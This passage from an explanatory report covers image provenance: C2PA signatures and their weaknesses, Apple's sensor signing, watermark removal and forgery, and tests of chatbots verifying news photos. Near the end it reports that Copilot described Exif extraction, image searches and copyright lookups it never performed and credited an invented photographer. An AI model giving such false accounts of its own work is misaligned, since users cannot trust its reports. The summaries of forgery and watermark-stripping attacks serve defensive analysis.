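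The usual remedy is revocation, in which the issuer of a certificate declares that others should no longer rely on it. This works only if the revocation reaches validators. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, cite the Nikon case as an example of this failing. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature on Horshack's AI image as valid. Verifieddit, another approved tool, correctly reported it as invalid, but neither tool mentioned the revocation.

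C2PA makes these checks optional for privacy reasons, but it also forbids the main alternative, in which a validator downloads a list of all revoked certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that lists protect privacy much better, and they seem to be right, because someone who downloads the whole list doesn't reveal which certificate they are checking.

How much a revocation counts against a picture depends on how many certificates the company withdrew and why. Nikon withdrew all of them, so honest photographers lost their credentials along with the forged pug image. A revoked Nikon record from September 2025 is about as likely on a genuine photograph as on a forgery from the same service, so a model should treat it much like a missing record. If a company instead revokes only one device's certificate after finding forgeries from that device, the revocation is evidence against the device's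 other pictures.

### Gaps in the specification and its checking tools

Golaszewski and colleagues include researchers from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and the US National Security Agency. They released their critique in April 2026, along with the first analysis of C2PA's core protocols by formal methods, which check mathematically what an attacker could do. They describe the underlying cryptography as battle-tested and attribute the faults to how C2PA uses it.

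One fault is that someone can replace a record's trusted time-stamp, because the time-stamp covers the signature but nothing in the signed data refers back to the time-stamp. The researchers did this to an image, and a verification site showed the altered date without a warning. An honest time-stamping service certifies only the current time, so a replacement from one should make a signature look newer than it is. Someone could use this to present last year's signed photograph of a bridge collapse as today's. It could also harm an honest photographer, because a picture signed before a key was compromised could appear to have been signed afterwards.

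Golaszewski and colleagues found that Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the GPS coordinates out of the file's hash. When they changed the coordinates in a signed picture, an approved validator displayed the false location without detecting the change. Developers should therefore give a model only the fields that the signature covers, or clearly mark the others as unsigned.

The researchers also found a picture from an official Arizona pilot scheme that validated in January 2025 but failed validation a year later, although nobody had changed the file. This could be a problem for archives, which keep files for many years.

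Approval by the conformance program is not enough to decide which validator to believe. Golaszewski and colleagues write that the program relies largely on companies' reports about their own products, does not examine source code, and sets no security requirements for validators. An application that gives a model a validation result should also include the validator's name and version, whether it checked for revocation, and when it ran.

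The researchers conclude overall that C2PA meets neither of the two security goals it claims nor any of three others that they consider essential. Criticizing it on those three is somewhat harsh, because one of them is to detect a change to any part of a file, and C2PA deliberately leaves parts unprotected so that a photographer can remove a location. Even though the gap is intentional, a false location beside a valid signature can still mislead a reader.

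C2PA does not seem to have published a reply. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification include some of their suggestions. Version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

### Photographs of screens

A forger can display an AI-generated bridge collapse on a good monitor and photograph it with a signing camera. Better cryptography would not prevent this, because the key, the certificate, the software and the validator all work as intended.

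Sony uses depth data to help detect photographs of flat screens. Digital Camera World's *Thank you, Sony! Camera Verify combats fake photos with 3D image authentication* describes a service, then in beta, that adds this data from the camera's sensor so that a checker can see whether the subject was three-dimensional. The article calls the system tamper-proof, which is too strong a claim without published error rates. A bridge on the far side of a valley might also produce little measurable depth, so the method may work least well on the large, distant scenes that news photographers often cover.

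Forensic detectors don't depend on the signature, so a checker should still run one on a signed picture. In the tests described earlier, the detector DRCT missed more fakes when images were re-photographed, but its "fake" verdict kept most of its value as evidence. The model can also look for a monitor's edge, reflections on glass or a visible pixel grid, though a careful forger will avoid all of them.

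### What Apple's Reference Image changes

Apple's Reference Image, an optional mode on the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, moves the signature to the start of the process and does not rely on C2PA. In its technical paper of 15 September, Apple (2026) argues that systems that sign a finished picture allow someone to insert false data between the sensor and the signature, or to alter the picture through a compromised operating system.

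In Apple's design, the sensor restarts in a special mode and signs the pixel data immediately after capture, before the operating system receives it. Any later change to the pixels invalidates the signature. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, adds that each sensor generates its own key pair on the production line and never releases the private key. The phone's security chip separately signs the few values that come from elsewhere, such as the zoom setting.

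The phone stores the raw sensor data, which isn't yet a viewable picture, as what Apple calls a secure digital negative. If the photographer chooses to develop it, the phone uploads the negative to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple says it designed so that even Apple cannot see the data. The servers check the signatures and do the minimum processing needed to produce an image, using software that outside experts can inspect. Apple then signs the result. The photographer can freely edit the ordinary photograph, while the reference image still shows what the sensor captured.

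Apple also dates the photograph with two signed time tokens instead of the phone's own clock. The phone collects a token from Apple every 15 minutes on average, and another after it takes the picture. If the tokens are stamped 07:30 and 07:46, the photograph was taken between those times. A phone that had been offline for two days could still take a reference image, but the interval would be two days or more.

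If all this works as described, someone who took over an iPhone's operating system could not repeat the Pixel result, because the sensor would not have signed the fabricated pixels. Apple has also planned for failures with a revocation system that can withdraw a single photograph or every photograph from one sensor, according to a passage from its paper quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026). This is much more precise than Nikon's recall. It also relies partly on judgment, since Apple uses a private AI model to assess whether raw data have the physical characteristics it expects from its sensors. According to Gregory, if the pictures from one sensor drift far enough from what Apple expects, Apple can revoke them all.

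Gregory, who helped build early tools for verified photography at WITNESS, calls Apple's capture method the most reliable yet. But he notes that Apple's paper does not say whether the fraud analysis looks for photographs of screens. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same objection. Before the launch, Buchanan had predicted that Apple's control over its hardware might push attackers towards photographing screens.

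The time limits could even make a photographed screen more convincing. If someone photographs a monitor this morning while it shows a 2016 picture of a bridge collapse, the reference image will carry this morning's time, which is correct for the photograph but ten years too late for the collapse. Reference Image also does not use location data to verify a picture, so a model would still need other evidence of where the bridge is.

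All reference images carry the same Apple signature, and Apple designed them so that outsiders can't tell whether two came from the same phone. This privacy protects photographers in dangerous places, but it also prevents a model from giving less weight to images from a suspicious phone. The model has to depend on Apple to find the bad sensor and on the checking tool to have current revocation data.

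No independent tests of Reference Image seem to have appeared by early December 2026. PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* (2026) reports on a similar proposal from ETH Zurich to sign images, video and audio inside the sensor chip. "Foolproof" is an overstatement, since such a chip would sign a photo of a monitor as readily as a photo of a real scene.

### Weighting by signer, device and date

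Because "signed" covers all of these cases, no single weight suits every signed record. C2PA's trust model starts from the identity attached to the signing key, and an AI model should start there too when it judges a record. The table shows one reasonable way to interpret the main kinds of record as of December 2026.

| Record, with all other checks passed | Main known weakness | Reasonable treatment |
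|---|---|---|
| Pixel Camera, Level 2 | A compromised phone can sign a picture it did not take | Good support for a camera origin in ordinary cases, not enough alone when much is at stake |
| Nikon Z6 III, from the 2025 service | Demonstrated forgeries, and Nikon revoked every certificate | About the same as no record, even if a validator reports it as valid |
| Apple Reference Image | Photographs of screens, and no independent tests yet | Strong support that an iPhone sensor captured these pixels, if revocation data are current |
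| An AI service's declaration that it generated the picture | Someone might want to discredit a real photograph | Strong support for an AI origin |
| A newspaper's record with no camera history | The newspaper may be mistaken | The newspaper's own statement, as reliable as the newspaper |

A weakness usually exists before anyone announces it. Buchanan wrote that he had reported the Android problems at least 90 days before he published, so they existed by late May 2026. A Pixel record from June is therefore no safer than one from September. A model should give less weight to records made from the earliest date the attack could have worked, if that date is known, not from the date of the news report.

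A revocation or a newly published flaw should therefore reopen old decisions. Suppose a newsroom's system accepted 200 pictures that each started at even odds of being genuine and had a camera record with an assumed likelihood ratio of 1,000. The expected number of fakes among them is about 0.2. If a new flaw means that the ratio should have been 10, that number rises to about 18. The newsroom should recheck the pictures that support serious claims, starting with those that had no other corroboration. It shouldn't delete all 200, since about 182 are probably genuine.

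A model that keeps no memory of past questions cannot do this by itself. The application has to store each picture's signer, device type, assurance level, signing time and validation result so that it can find the affected pictures later. It also has to give the model current information about known flaws. Otherwise, a model whose training ended in July 2026 would continue to assess Pixel records without accounting for Buchanan's findings.

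### Who will pay for a forged record

These attacks arguably matter little for ordinary pictures. Horshack and Buchanan showed that forgery is possible, but that doesn't show it is common. Most people who post a fake picture of a celebrity or a flood have no reason to compromise a phone first, since their audience will never check for a signed record. Golaszewski and colleagues call provenance signals a useful partial step and direct their warning at high-stakes uses such as journalism, financial disclosures and legal evidence. If someone uploads a signed holiday photograph and asks whether it is real, the signature can reasonably make a model a good deal more confident that it is.

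The argument depends on the cost of forgery compared with the gain. Let $K$ be the cost of a forged record, $V$ the gain if people believe the fake, and $\Delta$ the amount by which the record raises the probability that they do. Ignoring the risk of punishment, a forged record is worth buying if

$$V>\frac{K}{\Delta}$$

If $K$ is $200 and $\Delta$ is 20 percentage points, both invented figures, forgery pays when the gain exceeds $1,000. A fraudulent insurance claim for $30,000 would exceed that threshold, but a joke picture would not.

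Both the price and $\Delta$ can change. Buchanan's original attack required work on the phone's hardware, but much easier methods had appeared by the time he published. One person with a compromised phone could also sign pictures for many customers. If that brought the price down to $5, forgery would pay for any gain above $25, and ordinary pictures would begin to lose their protection. $\Delta$ depends partly on how much weight models give to signatures, so a model that gives them too much weight makes forging them more profitable. If checkers start to accept any signed picture and $\Delta$ rises to 80 points, a forged record at the original $200 is worth buying for any gain above $250.

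In the disputes where forgers spend the most money, a valid record could even count against a picture. Suppose 2 per cent of honest insurance claimants send photographs with a valid camera record, but 6 per cent of fraudulent claimants do, because some of them paid for one. The likelihood ratio for "genuine" is then one-third. The insurer could change this by asking every customer to use a signing app like the one described earlier. If 90 per cent of honest claimants complied and the fraudulent share stayed at 6 per cent, the ratio would rise to 15, though fraudsters would have a new reason to attack the app.

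## Attacks on watermarks and signals that contradict each other

Suppose someone obtains a false camera record for an AI-generated image of a bridge collapse. If the image generator put a watermark in the pixels, the file now carries two signals that point to different origins. How much a model can learn from the conflict depends on how easily people can remove a watermark from a generated image or add one to a real photograph.

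### How a decoder decides that a mark is present

Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the two neural networks behind Google's watermark. The encoder $f$ takes a finished picture $x$ and returns a marked copy $f(x)$. The decoder $g$ takes any picture and returns a score. Google's engineers trained the two together so that marked pictures score high and unmarked ones low, under the condition

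$$d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon$$

where $d$ measures how different two pictures look to a person and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference allowed. Training included everyday changes such as compression, so the decoder learned to find the mark afterwards. The mark can also hold a payload, a string of bits that might identify the generator.

A watermark that carries more data or is harder to remove tends to be more visible. Logos, pixel art and sparse drawings are especially hard to watermark, and Gowal and colleagues note that leaving some kinds of content unmarked can improve results overall. A missing watermark is therefore weaker evidence about the origin of a logo than about the origin of a detailed street scene.

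Engineers turn the score into a yes or no by running the decoder on a large set of unmarked pictures and choosing a threshold that only a small share of them exceed. That share is the false-alarm rate, which Gowal and colleagues set at 0.1 per cent in their benchmark. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but makes the decoder miss more marks that compression or cropping has weakened.

Meta's Pixel Seal watermark carries 256 bits. On an unmarked picture, the decoder's output is effectively random and matches any given payload in about 128 bits. If a checker requires 192 matching bits, an unmarked picture passes less than once in a thousand trillion tries. If it requires only 154, the rate is about 1 in 1,400, and a checker that tries 1,000 possible payloads will find a false match about half the time. These figures assume that the decoded bits are independent. Gowal and colleagues warn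 that similar assumptions have given misleading false-alarm rates, and they count errors on large datasets instead.

### Removal and forgery weaken different readings

As before, let $w$ be the share of synthetic pictures in which a checker finds an AI mark, and let $v$ be the share of genuine photographs in which it finds one. Finding a mark multiplies the odds that a picture is synthetic by $w/v$, and finding none multiplies them by $(1-w)/(1-v)$. The rates in this table are invented.

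| | $w$ | $v$ | Multiplier if a mark is found | Multiplier if none is found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few attacks | 40% | 0.1% | 400 | 0.60 |
| Removal is common | 5% | 0.1% | 50 | 0.95 |
| Forgery is common | 40% | 10% | 4 | 0.67 |
| Both are common | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 1.06 |

When attackers remove watermarks, the absence of one is almost no evidence that an image is genuine, but finding one is still good evidence that it was generated. Forgery makes a detected watermark a hundred times weaker as evidence and barely changes what can be inferred from its absence. In the last row, finding a watermark makes the image more likely to be genuine. That could happen in a dispute where one side fabricates pictures with a generator that adds no watermark and also forges watermarks on the other side's photographs to discredit them.

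### How well watermarks resist removal

Current watermarks survive ordinary sharing much better than they survive deliberate attempts to remove them. In July 2026, a SynthID watermark exposed a picture of US senator Mitch McConnell as a hoax. The mark was still readable after people had taken screenshots of the picture and shared it across several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. Whoever made the picture had apparently not tried to remove the mark.

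*MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no knowledge of the watermark's design and no access to its detector. Across nine watermarking schemes, it cut the share of payload bits that decoders read correctly to an average of 53 per cent, where guessing gives 50. It also worked on all 20 SynthID images tested, with Gemini used to check for the watermark. This shows that SynthID can be removed without visible damage, though 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 86 per cent. A faster version of the attack took half a second per image.

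Cao and colleagues report that UnMarker, a tool for removing watermarks from AI images, fails against schemes that build the mark into the random noise from which a generator starts. The University of Waterloo's earlier announcement, *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, therefore overstated the tool's abilities when it said UnMarker could remove any AI image watermark. The attack that Cao and colleagues developed works against those noise-based schemes too. They also built a detector for traces of their attack and found it promising. If such detectors prove reliable, signs that a watermark was removed could be a reason to distrust an image.

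Young and colleagues at Microsoft think California's requirement for hard-to-remove marks goes beyond what is technically feasible, though the law allows for technical limits.

A mark can also disappear when nobody wants to remove it. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Away the Evidence*, explain why ordinary AI editing can do this. A diffusion-based editor first mixes the picture $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$:

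$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The editor then rebuilds a natural-looking picture from the mixture. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 for a light edit and close to 0 for a heavy one. The watermark is part of $x_0$, so its power relative to the noise is proportional to $\bar\alpha_t/(1-\bar\alpha_t)$. Going from $\bar\alpha_t=0.9$ to $\bar\alpha_t=0.1$ reduces this ratio 81-fold. The bridge is large and familiar enough for the editor to reconstruct, but natural pictures don't contain the watermark's faint pattern, so the editor tends to smooth it away.

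Qi and colleagues describe the results in their tables as hypothetical, so the paper supports the mechanism but doesn't measure how often it happens. It is still a good reason not to treat a missing mark as a sign of bad intent, because someone who brightened a generated picture with an AI tool may have accidentally erased the first company's mark, and the tool may have added its own.

### Forged marks on real photographs

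Forging a watermark has had less attention than removing one, but it can do more harm to an honest photographer. *Reject and Report* (November 2026) warns that a forged mark can discredit an authentic photograph by making it appear AI-generated, and demonstrates this on a photograph from a US military image service.

*Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) presents an attack that can remove a watermark or put it on another picture, using only one watermarked picture and no knowledge of the scheme. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, describes two forgeries against schemes that hide the watermark in a generator's starting noise. One transfers the watermark to an existing picture, and the other produces a new picture that carries it. Both are possible because nothing ties the watermark to what the picture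 shows.

The evidence on SynthID is less clear. Weatherbed reported in *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* that a software developer claimed in April 2026 to be able to strip SynthID marks or insert them into other works. Google denied this, saying in a statement quoted by AI Directory that it is "incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks". The statement addresses removal more directly than insertion. A model has no good reason yet to assume that forged SynthID marks are common, but it shouldn't assume they are impossible.

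A watermark's resistance to removal is a poor guide to its resistance to forgery. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026) found that the Stable Signature scheme resisted forgery but was vulnerable to removal, while Gaussian Shading resisted removal but failed against forgery. A positive reading from Stable Signature therefore deserves more trust than one from Gaussian Shading, and a checking tool should name the scheme along with the result.

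Two defences look practical. *Reject and Report* proposes a mark whose checker can recognise a forgery and report it, instead of accepting the mark or finding nothing. The second defence is for watermarks that lead to a stored record. The checker computes the picture's fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprint of the picture that the record describes. If somebody copied the mark from a portrait onto the bridge photograph, the two fingerprints will differ greatly. Awan and Collomosse (2026), in *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, show how to make this comparison without publishing the stored fingerprint. The comparison can't help with a mark that simply means "AI-generated", because that mark doesn't lead to a record.

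### Why a public detector helps an attacker

Google at first let only trusted testers use its SynthID checking service. It opened the service to everyone on 7 October 2026, according to *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* (Voss, 2026). OpenAI has let developers build its verification tool into their own software since July.

An attacker can use a public detector to find out whether an attack worked. If a removal method succeeds on 60 per cent of pictures, a forger who uses it on every fake and posts them all unchecked leaves a readable mark on 40 per cent. A forger with access to a detector can post only the pictures in which it finds no mark, so $w$ drops to nearly zero for that forger's work. Forged marks can be tested in the same way. Security researchers call this an oracle attack. Young and colleagues advise companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks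 or unique keys, before they open a detector to the public. For forensic detectors, they also recommend limiting the number of queries and withholding confidence scores.

That last piece of advice creates a problem for AI assistants. A model needs the score to weigh a reading properly, but an assistant that repeats the score to anyone who asks becomes a detector that reveals its scores to the public. An application could give the model a likelihood ratio and have it report the reading to the user only as found, not found or unclear.

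Closing public detectors again would not undo the damage, since Cao and colleagues succeeded without one. It would also stop ordinary people from checking carelessly made fakes like the McConnell picture, which are probably far more common than carefully made ones.

### A record of human editing on an AI picture

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek and colleagues, March 2026) tested what happens when a signed record and a watermark disagree. The researchers generated 500 pictures with the image model Stable Diffusion XL and watermarked them all with Pixel Seal. They then signed two versions of each picture, one with a record that truthfully declared AI generation and one with a record that listed only an edit in a photo editor and left out the picture's source.

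Both records had valid signatures, and the watermark was equally readable in both versions. When the researchers submitted both versions of one picture to the public Content Credentials checking site, it labelled the first as AI-generated and the second as edited by a person. The site did not check for a watermark, and its only warning was about an unrecognised certificate issuer.

The study sorts pictures into four states, one of which has two parts:

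| | No AI watermark found | AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| No valid record | No signal from either source | Evidence of AI use, with no history |
| Valid record | The record is the only signal | Record declares AI: the signals agree. Record omits AI: the signals conflict |

The proposed joint check reads both signals and looks up the state that matches their combination. The researchers tested it on 3,500 images, 500 in each of seven conditions, and it classified every one correctly. Of these images, 2,000 were in the conflicting state, including 1,500 that the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. Even after these changes, the decoder read at least 90 per cent of the payload bits in every image, above the 75 per cent threshold.

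The perfect score mostly confirms that Pixel Seal survives mild processing, since the rest of the check is a lookup table, which is unlikely to make mistakes. The researchers used one watermark with a payload they already knew, and nobody tried to remove it. They made their own signing certificates, which a validator with a trust list would not accept. Every picture was synthetic, so the test can't measure how often the check would wrongly flag a genuine photograph with a valid record.

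It also left out the state that a careful forger would aim for, a valid record with no watermark. The researchers argue that someone who strips the mark leaves "an observable absence". But genuine photographs have no AI mark either, so its absence doesn't show that someone removed it. The researchers later concede that even a joint check would miss a contradiction if the mark had been lost. The check is worth running because it takes little effort and catches people who forget about the watermark, but a clean result should add very little confidence.

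### Sixty combinations and two reliable routes

Young and colleagues asked which combinations of results deserve high confidence. They assumed that a company generates and signs media in a secure data centre, adds a watermark, stores a fingerprint and keeps a copy of every record. A checker then looks for the record, the watermark and the fingerprint, each of which can match, fail to match, be missing or be unreachable.

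Of the 60 combinations Young and colleagues list, 20 give high confidence that the file is exactly what the company signed. In 16 of these, the file has an attached record that validates. In the other four, the attached record is missing or doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored record whose hash matches the file. The remaining 40 combinations range from low confidence to no conclusion. These figures count possible combinations, not files. Young and colleagues expect most files to carry no usable signal until signed records are more widespread.

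The second route still needs an exact hash match. The watermark can therefore help recover the record of a file that lost it in transit, but not that of a screenshot or a copy that a platform also recompressed, even if the decoder reads the mark clearly.

The scheme can also miss a conflict between the attached record and the watermark. Once an attached record validates, the procedure stops, because Young and colleagues see no need to check the watermark. The misleading pictures in the Nemecek study would therefore pass with high confidence if they had a certificate from a listed authority. None of the 60 combinations, which Young and colleagues say aren't exhaustive, pairs a valid attached record with a watermark that leads to the record of a different picture. A developer who takes high confidence in the file to mean that the picture is genuine will miss the most useful warning the watermark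 can give.

### A small edit that makes a real photograph look synthetic

Young and colleagues describe three attack scenarios. In one, an attacker strips the record and watermark from an AI picture and signs it as a camera photograph with a stolen certificate. A validator detects this only if somebody has reported the theft. In another, an attacker changes the date in a photograph's unsigned metadata to make a current event look old or an old one current. The third is the most troubling because every signal in it is true.

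Suppose a contractor wants people to doubt the photograph of the collapsed bridge. The contractor opens it in an AI editor and erases a bird from the sky. The editor adds a watermark and a signed record that truthfully declares an AI edit. The contractor posts the copy and invites everyone to check it. A tool that reads only the watermark labels the copy as AI, and people conclude that the collapse never happened.

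A good display of the signed record would defeat this by showing a thumbnail of the original and highlighting the patch of sky where the bird had been. But the contractor can strip the record and leave the watermark. A tool that follows Microsoft's advice would then display nothing, which at least doesn't mislead anyone. A public watermark detector would still report AI.

A model that has only the watermark to go on has to consider three possibilities: the picture is generated, it is a real photograph with an AI edit, or it is an untouched photograph. Suppose that, before the check, these make up 20, 5 and 75 per cent of disputed pictures, and that a decoder finds a mark in 40 per cent of the first group, 50 per cent of the second and 0.1 per cent of the third. After a positive reading, the probabilities are about 76, 24 and 1 per cent. The picture is then very unlikely to be an untouched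 photograph, but there is still about a one in four chance that a camera took it.

If people in this dispute are known to make trivial edits, the second group might be 20 per cent and the third 60 per cent. The same reading then gives a 55 per cent probability that the picture is a real photograph with an AI edit. In both cases it is nearly certain that AI was used on the file, but a model that treats this as proof that AI made the scene helps the contractor.

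The size of the edit also matters. Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) warned that some edits, such as recolouring a small flower in the background, may be too small for SynthID to label and detect. An attacker who wanted to trigger the mark would have to make a large enough change. The limit also means that a negative reading can't rule out a small AI edit, even in an important part of the picture.

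The photographer's best defence is the original file, ideally with a signed record that predates the edited copy. Young and colleagues suggest that shared databases of such records could eventually let a checker recover the original. Until those databases exist, the model can search for earlier copies and compare the roadway in each.

### What to show the public and what to give a model

Because of attacks like these, Young and colleagues advise the makers of checking tools to consider showing the public only high-confidence results and reserving weaker signals, such as a possible fingerprint match, for forensic investigators who know how those signals fail. This is good advice for a website that gives a one-line answer to millions of people, because few of them will look up what a watermark's false-alarm rate means.

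A model can do more with weak evidence than such a website can. A recompressed copy of the bridge photograph might have no attached record, but have a watermark that leads to a stored record and a close fingerprint match. Microsoft's scheme rates this as low confidence because the hash doesn't match. But the model could compare the copy with the stored thumbnail and find no visible difference except size. If this evidence together had a likelihood ratio of 20 for "this is a copy of the signed picture", a model that began with a probability of 50 per cent should end at 95, whereas a model given only high-confidence results would stay at 50.

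Showing only strong results can also hide the evidence against them. In the Nemecek case, if the certificate were trusted, the record of human editing would be strong enough to show but the watermark would not, so the user would see only the misleading evidence.

One argument against passing every signal to the model is that models handle such signals badly. In the X-ray experiment described earlier, a single unsigned field made a medical model reject every genuine image. More signals also give an attacker more places to interfere. Both are reasons for the application to state each signal's source and error rate and to calculate their combined effect itself, as it could for the X-rays.

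The model should be restrained in reporting weak signals. It can use one to decide what to check next without presenting it as a finding. When it does mention one, it should say how reliable the signal is.

### When two signals disagree

Some signals that seem to contradict each other can both be true. In the Nemecek study, the misleading record listed an edit by a person and the watermark indicated an AI generator. These are compatible because people often edit AI pictures. The record is incomplete, but a model that reads it as a claim of human origin is adding something the signer never stated. An AI watermark does, however, count against a record that lists the image as a camera capture.

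The order of events can also rule out some explanations. Adding a watermark changes the pixels, so a file watermarked after signing no longer matches its signed hash. If the hash still matches, the watermark was there when the signing tool produced the record. The watermark could still be forged if the record comes from an editing program, because an attacker could add it to a real photograph before opening the photograph in the editor. An attacker has hardly any opportunity to do this when a camera creates the record at the moment of capture.

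A missing watermark can be informative for the same reason. OpenAI says images from ChatGPT now carry both a signed record and a SynthID watermark. If a recent file has a valid OpenAI record and a matching hash but no readable watermark, compression can't explain its absence, because the file hasn't changed since it was signed. The image may be a type that is hard to watermark, or the decoder may have failed. The signed declaration of AI use is still much stronger evidence than the missing watermark, so the model should still conclude that AI was used and mention the discrepancy.

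Now suppose the bridge photograph has a valid record from a phone camera that lists no AI processing, a matching hash, and a positive reading for an AI watermark. Because the hash matches, nobody could have added the watermark after signing, which leaves three main explanations. The decoder may have falsely detected a watermark in a real photograph. Someone may have used a compromised phone to sign a generated picture, as in the Pixel case. Or someone may have photographed a generated picture on a screen, and the watermark survived.

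To compare them, assume that 1 per cent of genuine photographs carry a valid camera record, and that only 10 per cent of fakes with such a record still have a readable mark, because most people who go to the trouble of getting a record will also avoid or remove the mark. The table gives the probability that the picture is AI-generated, starting from 50 per cent.

| Decoder's false-alarm rate | 1 fake in 100,000 has a camera record | 1 fake in 1,000 has one |
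|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

With the looser decoder, the answer depends almost entirely on how common forged camera records are, which nobody knows. The model should then report that the two signals conflict and that it can't tell which is wrong. With the stricter decoder, the watermark is the more credible signal at either forgery rate. Whether the model can reach a verdict therefore depends on the false-alarm rate an engineer chose months earlier, so a tool that returns only "watermark detected" omits the most important number.

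If the decoder is the strict one, the model should tell the user that the file has both a valid camera record and a strong AI watermark, and that an ordinary photograph of a real scene should not have both. It should explain that the watermark is more likely to be right, because false alarms are so rare and nobody could have added the mark after the phone signed the file. It should conclude that the picture is very probably AI-generated and does not support the story of the collapse. The bridge may still have fallen this morning, since people sometimes illustrate true reports with fake pictures.

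## What deployed assistants do with pictures

An assistant can report a conflict like that one only if its developer has connected it to tools that read signed records and watermarks. Until late 2025, the leading assistants seem to have lacked these tools. Someone who uploaded the bridge photograph got an answer based on how the picture looked and what the assistant found on the web. Google and OpenAI now offer both kinds of check, but these cover only some pictures, and Google's assistant has given wrong answers even after running them.

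### Ten news photographs in 2025

The best-known test of assistants, from 2025, is already out of date. According to CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave ten photographs of news events to seven chatbots: Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and two versions of ChatGPT. All ten were genuine, widely published work by photojournalists. The testers asked whether each picture was real, where and when the photographer took it, and what its source was.

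Only 14 of the 280 answers gave the right place, date and photographer, which was the standard for success. GPT-5, the newest model, met it just over a quarter of the time, so if each chatbot gave 40 answers, GPT-5 produced about 11 of the 14 successes. The standard was strict, because a user who wants to know whether a bridge fell this morning usually needs only the place and date. The chatbots got the photographer's name wrong most often.

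Most of the failures came from how the chatbots searched. Most of the chatbots described the picture in words and searched for those words, whereas a reverse image search compares the picture itself with a database. One version of ChatGPT mistook a kitchen damaged by an earthquake in Morocco for one shelled in Ukraine, since "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" describes both. GPT-5 did better partly because it sometimes seemed to run a reverse image search.

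The chatbots also gave some clues too much weight. Perplexity correctly placed a flood photograph in Valencia from a car's number plate, the buildings and the muddy water. Grok noticed many of the same clues but placed the flood in Venice, Italy, because of a shirt that read "Venice Beach". People wear such shirts everywhere, so this one was very weak evidence of location. In another picture, most of the chatbots read out-of-focus signs that helped them find the exact street. This ability could be useful when a picture is too new for an image search to find.

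Every chatbot called at least one of the genuine photographs AI-generated, and the older version of ChatGPT did so for six of the ten. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza because its search had not found the picture at any reputable outlet. A failed search is good evidence of a fake only if the search usually finds published photographs. If it found a hypothetical 20 per cent of them, a failed search would multiply the odds that a picture is fake by at most 1.25.

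Copilot's errors included descriptions of checks it never ran. When it was asked about a screenshot of an earthquake photograph from Myanmar, its answer described extracting Exif data that the file did not contain, running several image searches and consulting US copyright records. It then credited the picture to a John Smith in Moscow. A user can't tell an invented check from a real one by reading the answer, so an application should display the output of any tool it runs separately from the model's text.

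### Fakes that assistants accepted

*AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025), an article by the news agency AFP, reported the opposite error, in which assistants accepted AI-generated pictures as real. While people in the Philippines were looking for Elizaldy Co, a former lawmaker facing corruption charges, a picture appeared to show him in Portugal. Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-style search tool, told them it was authentic, but a web developer had made it "for fun" with Google's own image generator. Gemini and Copilot also accepted a picture of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir that AFP traced to Gemini.

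Both pictures came from Google's tools, which add a SynthID watermark, so a decoder could probably have identified them as AI-generated. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* announced SynthID checks for images on 20 November 2025, a day before AFP's article appeared in New Zealand. The assistants in these two cases therefore answered without the check, so their answers are not evidence of how well it works.

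Two months later, Chomnalez and Marchl tested three chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online (*AI Fools Itself*, 2026). They made 20 videos of false stories with OpenAI's Sora and used a free tool to remove the moving Sora logo from a copy of each. They asked each chatbot "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about every video, which gave 40 answers per chatbot with the logo and 40 without it.

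| Chatbot | Failed without the logo | Failed with the logo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

The chatbots relied heavily on a visible mark that anyone can remove or copy. Grok sometimes misread even that mark, and attributed one video to "Sora News", which does not exist. Chomnalez and Marchl scored harshly by counting a refusal to answer as a failure. But the test was also lenient, because every video was fake and a chatbot that always answered "AI" would have passed. The results therefore can't show how reliable a "real" or "AI" answer from these chatbots is.

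OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT "does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI-generated". ChatGPT disclosed this to users in only 2.5 per cent of NewsGuard's tests. An assistant without a detector can still find an old copy of a video or a fact check of the video's story, but it should explain that this is how it checked the video.

NewsGuard removed the visible marks from five images made by Google's generator, and Gemini recognised all five. It probably read the SynthID watermark, but an outside tester sees only the answer and can't rule out that Gemini guessed correctly from the pixels. Five out of five is also compatible with a true success rate as low as 55 per cent. The Decoder presumes that the test used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4, and all three companies have since released newer models.

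### Full Fact's test during the news

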